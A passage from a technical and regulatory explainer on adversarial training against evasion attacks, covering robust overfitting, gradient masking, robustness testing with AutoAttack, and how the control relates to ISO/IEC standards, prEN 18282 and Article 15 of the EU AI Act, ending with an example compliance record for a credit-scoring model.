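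The remedy is early stopping. As with collapse, the team keeps the saved version that does best on held-out data. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this and ended within 0.2 points of the best version from any point in training. Other common remedies, including stronger regularisation and masking parts of the images, did no better on their own. Early stopping also let plain PGD training match TRADES, which had looked like a clear advance. A reviewer assessing a new training method should therefore ask whether the older method it is compared with was also stopped early.

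If the team uses the test set to pick the best version of the model during early stopping, the reported score is no longer an independent measurement. The images used to pick that version need to be separate from those used to calculate the final score.

Wang and colleagues report that their generated images eliminated this kind of overfitting. That helps where a good generator exists, as for small photographs, but a fraud team may not have one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training and calls early stopping and weight averaging partial remedies.

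### Attacks the model did not train on

OWASP's warning about new attack methods covers both attackers who use a better search within the same budget and attackers who make a kind of change that the budget didn't include.

PGD-based training holds up fairly well against better searches. When Zhang and colleagues increased their attack from 20 steps to 1,000, the more strongly hardened network lost only 0.2 points. They also entered a TRADES model in a 2018 competition, where it was tested against the five best attacks from other teams, which had access only to the model's labels. It came first out of about 2,000 entries, and fooling it took a change 11% larger on average than fooling the runner-up. The defenders hadn't chosen these attacks, but the competition ranked the defences without giving a robust accuracy.

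There is much less reason to expect protection outside the budget. Two common budgets for CIFAR-10 images are a maximum-norm budget, which lets every colour value change by up to 8/255, and a Euclidean budget of 0.5. An image has 3,072 colour values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, more than three times the Euclidean budget. But an attacker with the Euclidean budget could change a single value by 127 steps out of 255, about sixteen times what the maximum-norm budget allows. Neither budget contains the other, so a score under one does not guarantee the same score under the other. Stickers, rotations and blur lie outside both.

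A team should therefore keep at least one whole category of changes out of training and test on it. A team that trains an image model on faint noise might test it on patches and rotations. A malware team might train on appended bytes and test on repacked files, after checking that they still run. A fraud team might train on split payments and test on altered timing. Each team should report the results for each kind of change separately, because an average could hide one that nearly always evades the model. The published scores above all come from images, so malware and fraud teams can use the same test method but can't infer what score to expect.

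### Testing the test

High robust accuracy may only mean that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. The best-known cause is gradient masking, where the model gives a gradient-based attack no useful direction to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. The rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started. If the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, the attack may well work again.

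Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common gradient masking was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year and circumvented seven. Zhang and colleagues list four gradient-masking defences on CIFAR-10 that kept between 0% and 9% robust accuracy under such attacks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives three sources of gradient masking: operations that break the gradient, randomness in the model or its input, and long chains of repeated computation that make the gradient vanish or explode.

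The AI Exchange is inconsistent about gradient masking. Under #EVASION ROBUST MODEL, OWASP lists it as a way to address robustness problems and names adversarial training as a method for masking gradients. Under #OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, OWASP calls gradient masking "a fragile defense if used alone". The second description fits the evidence better. A team that applies #TRAINADVERSARIAL should want a model that resists attacks and still has informative gradients.

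A sound test starts with attacks stronger than those used in training. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its scores, combines four attacks, some gradient-based and some not. It has no settings to tune, so a tester can't weaken it by accident. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Attacks often succeed on different inputs, so two attacks that each leave 60% of inputs correct could together leave as few as 20%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack usually gives a score about 1 point higher than AutoAttack, so PGD is a reasonable check that takes less compute during development.

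AutoAttack is not enough to test every defence. The RobustBench leaderboard generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when they classify an input. Plain adversarial training meets these conditions. A team that adds random noise, input filtering or a separate detector also needs an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence. The leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench*, invites adaptive attacks even on listed models, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

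*MeanSparse* (2024) tested its defence against an adapted attack. All four top-scoring models in the table above use this defence, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Its developers wrote a version of PGD that avoids disturbing the features their method alters. This attack lowered accuracy further than ordinary 50-step PGD, but the method still gave a clear gain. The result is encouraging, although developers have less reason than outsiders to break their own defence.

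A reviewer should distrust a robustness claim if any of these appear:

- The report gives robust accuracy without the attack, norm and ε, or without the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained version.
- The only attack in the test is the one used in training.
- A single-step attack does more damage than many-step PGD, or an attack without access to the model does more than one with full access. The better-equipped attack should do at least as well, so it has probably failed.
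- Accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps or random restarts, which means the reported attack stopped too early.
- Accuracy stays high at very large budgets. With a maximum-norm budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so a model with ten equally common classes can't truly score above 10%.
- The score is far above the public record for the same data and budget, such as 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.
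- The team used the test set to choose which saved version to report.

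## What the control counts for under ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act

The #TRAINADVERSARIAL entry is little help to a team that has trained and tested a hardened model and wants the work to count towards a standard or a legal duty. Under "Useful standards", OWASP writes "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". It then quotes one line, "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset", from *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

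OWASP cites the line from Annex C of ENISA's report. HITRUST, a US organisation that maintains a security framework, cites it from section 4.1, where it appears among the controls specific to machine learning. It is non-binding advice in both places, and it is easy to satisfy, since "some" adversarial examples could mean a single batch generated with a one-step attack before training. Citing ENISA therefore supports the choice of adversarial training but doesn't show that the training was done well.

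The entry also links to OpenCRE, an OWASP catalogue that groups passages on the same topic from different security standards and guides. It helps readers find related requirements, but meeting one doesn't mean meeting the others.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples, but the entry cites no article of the Act. Elsewhere on the same page, OWASP cites Article 12, on record-keeping, in its advice on monitoring, so a reader could easily conclude that the Act has nothing on evasion.

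### The gap notes and ISO/IEC 24029

When an ISO/IEC standard is relevant to a control, OWASP usually adds a note headed "Gap" on how much of the control the standard covers. The heading can mislead, because OWASP reports full coverage in some of these notes. For example, the note on ISO 27002's logging controls begins "covers this control fully", but OWASP then warns that the standard has no details on AI attacks.

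The note closest to adversarial training is under #EVASION ROBUST MODEL. OWASP lists ISO/IEC TR 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, and comments that it covers general robustness but does not explicitly discuss robustness against adversarial inputs. "TR" means technical report, and only Part 1, an overview from 2021, is one. OWASP's note doesn't mention Part 2, on formal methods, which ISO and IEC added in 2023, or Part 3, on statistical methods. Part 3 went to a draft ballot in February 2026, according to the reference list of *Auto-ART* (2026).

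Part 2 weakens the note because it is about formal methods, which try to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a given region. If the region is everything within ε of an image, the proof also covers adversarial examples in that region, even if nobody uses the term.

Statistical methods estimate performance from a sample, so they measure robustness to evasion only if the sample includes attacked inputs. Random noise is a poor substitute, because a model could comfortably pass a noise test and still fail under PGD. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight, positive or negative, to each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image. If random noise moves every value up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about √3072, or 55, times the effect of one value. An attacker who moves each value by the same ε but chooses the directions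 can make all the effects add up, which shifts the score by 3,072 times the effect of one value, about 55 times as far as the noise does.

All three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 are about assessment. A team can use them to plan its tests, but they don't set standards for adversarial training, so OWASP's "not covered yet" was a fair description.

### ISO/IEC 27090

That description may now be out of date. On 14 October 2026, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems. Its official scope, given in ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), includes how to detect and mitigate these threats, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the standard by the firm IsecT, it covers at least a dozen threats, including evasion, with about a page of advice on each. Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and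 with each other. These interactions matter for adversarial training, which can make a model leak more about its training data and become more vulnerable to some backdoors.

The public summaries of the standard don't list its mitigations for evasion, so a team that wants to cite it for this control will have to buy a copy from ISO and check whether clause 7 names adversarial training. The standard has only about a page on each threat, so it seems unlikely to include detailed instructions on norms, budgets and attack steps.

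OWASP's August 2026 page predates the new standard, ISO/IEC 27090, so its line "Not covered yet" is not evidence about that standard unless OWASP has revised the line since October. Checking the live page before quoting the line would show whether it has changed.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that 27090 is guidance and gives no presumption of conformity with EU law. That presumption comes from a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the part of the law the standard covers. A provider that follows 27090 can use it as evidence of good practice, but has to make the case itself that it complies with the law.

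### What Article 15 asks of a provider

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring or biometric identification, or is connected with a product under the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Article 15 does not cover many familiar examples of evasion. Spam and forum-moderation filters are not in Annex III, and the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a car that misreads a traffic sign.

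Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for certain attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches among these attacks.

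The Act therefore names evasion without prescribing a particular defence. Adversarial training is one way to prevent it, and a provider may choose another that suits the system and its risks. Although the Act requires such measures only "where appropriate", the technical documentation has to demonstrate compliance, so a provider that leaves out adversarial training should be able to show an authority why.

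Paragraph 4 deals with errors and faults, while paragraph 5 deals with attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial causes of unwanted outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. A good score under PGD counts as evidence under paragraph 5, but it doesn't show that a diagnostic model will work reliably on images from a new brand of camera.

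The loss of clean accuracy also matters legally. Paragraph 1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* reproduces, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. A provider therefore can't meet the cybersecurity requirement by making the model too inaccurate for its purpose. Under paragraph 3, the provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If hardening lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87%, the provider can no longer declare 95%.

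Article 15 sets no minimum figure for accuracy or robustness. Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, it is safest to report clean and robust accuracy separately, because "87% accurate" could mean either.

Article 25(4) gives buyers of models some help by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A bank that rents a credit-scoring model could use this agreement to obtain the norm, ε, attack steps and both accuracies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds breaches of this duty to the offences that can bring a fine. The duty does not cover components published under a free and open-source licence,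 unless they are general-purpose AI models. A team that downloads a hardened image classifier from a public repository should therefore expect to do the measurements itself.

The Omnibus also adds a second way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires in its declaration of conformity, so the manufacturer still needs evidence about evasion where evasion is a relevant risk. The system must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

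### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). They sent the draft, prEN 18282, to their members for comment in May 2026. Only the contents list and opening pages of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), are freely available. They show the topics and principles but not the requirements.

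Clause 10.3, "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", has headings for the Act's five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Adversarial training would presumably go under "prevent". OWASP uses "control" for any measure that lowers a risk, but in the draft it means a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of threats or attacks. "Prevent" is 10.3.2 in the copy from the Slovenian standards institute but 10.3.1 in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, so it is safer to cite 10.3 as a whole.

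The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its definition of model evasion has no size limit, so a conspicuous sticker could count as evasion even if it is too large to be an adversarial example.

Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, with headings on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. A team that has recorded the attacks and who could carry them out already has material for each heading.

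Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, could supply the threshold that OWASP's entry lacks. In the scope, CEN-CENELEC describe the document as providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. These might be numerical thresholds or rules for how a provider sets its own. Rules seem more likely, because clause 11.9 takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for thresholds covering images, text and financial records.

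Clause 12 lists what a provider has to document: the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use.

The third principle in the introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided it can justify them in the technical documentation. A company without access to a model's weights could plausibly rely on this as a reason for not using adversarial training. A company that could use adversarial training but judged the loss of accuracy too great would do better to argue that the technique was not appropriate to the risks. The fourth principle is that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and that mitigation should be proportionate and based on evidence.

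OWASP states on its home page that the AI Exchange "shaped" both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, the draft security standard for the AI Act. Little public evidence confirms this. The official scope of 27090 doesn't mention OWASP, and the foreword of prEN 18282 credits only the responsible committee and working group. Such forewords rarely name outside contributors, so the omission is weak evidence against the claim. The unusual term "exposure-restricted data" appears in both the Exchange and the draft, which may be a sign of OWASP's influence, but either could have taken it from the other. Even if OWASP's influence was large, applying an Exchange control would give no presumption of conformity.

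There is also no simple way to carry work over from one document to another. In April 2026 *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported that no one had published a mapping between 27090 and prEN 18282. The May draft borrows its definition of data poisoning from a draft of 27090, with small changes, and has an annex relating its clauses to the AI Act. A provider using both standards will probably have to match the rest of their contents itself.

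### Where the law and the standard stand

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the Omnibus entered into force. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Retraining an old model with adversarial examples might count as a significant change, so a provider planning to do this after the deadline should take legal advice first.

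CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadlines of April and August 2025 for the whole set of standards on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. prEN 18282 was therefore still a draft after its enquiry and gave no presumption of conformity. According to its cover page, the text may change without notice.

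The delay could also affect who assesses some regulated products. Certain EU safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on such systems. Without a cybersecurity standard, it may need an outside assessor.

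### A record to keep

A provider can start its record now, because the final text is unlikely to change the required information much. The example below is for a credit-scoring model and uses only invented figures. The last column gives the clause of prEN 18282 whose title fits best.

| Item | Example entry | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| System | Credit-scoring model, version 4.2; high-risk under Annex III | 12.2 |
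| Threat | Applicants rearrange their finances just before applying, to turn a refusal into an approval | 12.4 |
| Attacker's knowledge | Tests assume full knowledge; most applicants see only the decision | 12.6 |
| Budget | Up to €2,000 moved between accounts and one account opened; income, age and repayment history fixed | 12.6 |
| Training | PGD within these limits, 10 steps, fresh examples at every update | 12.6 |
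| Test | PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and a search using decisions only; 10,000 held-out applications | 12.6 |
| Clean accuracy | 89.5%; 91.0% with ordinary training | 12.7 |
| Robust accuracy | 74%; 38% with ordinary training | 12.6 |
| Change kept out of training | Altered timing of deposits: 55%; 52% with ordinary training | 12.6 |
| Remaining risk | The model misjudges 26 in 100 attacked applications, and 45 in 100 with altered timing; staff review all loans above €10,000 | 12.5 |
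| Decision | Use the hardened model; review at each retraining | 12.6 |

The bank should add its reason for the decision. Hardening lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary applications and raises it by 36 points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally serious, hardening is worthwhile once more than 1.5 / (1.5 + 36), or 4%, of applications are manipulated. The bank estimates that 6% are. The row on timing shows where the training barely helped, and a reviewer would probably ask about that first.

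If the provider decides against the control, the record can be shorter but needs a fuller reason. For a skin-diagnosis model, the provider might write that clinic staff take the photographs themselves and that neither they nor the patients gain from a wrong answer. In a trial, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 93% to 86%, or seven more errors per 100 patients. Only staff accounts can access the model, and a dermatologist checks every result. The provider would reconsider if insurers began approving payments based on the model's output, because someone would then have a reason to alter the photographs.
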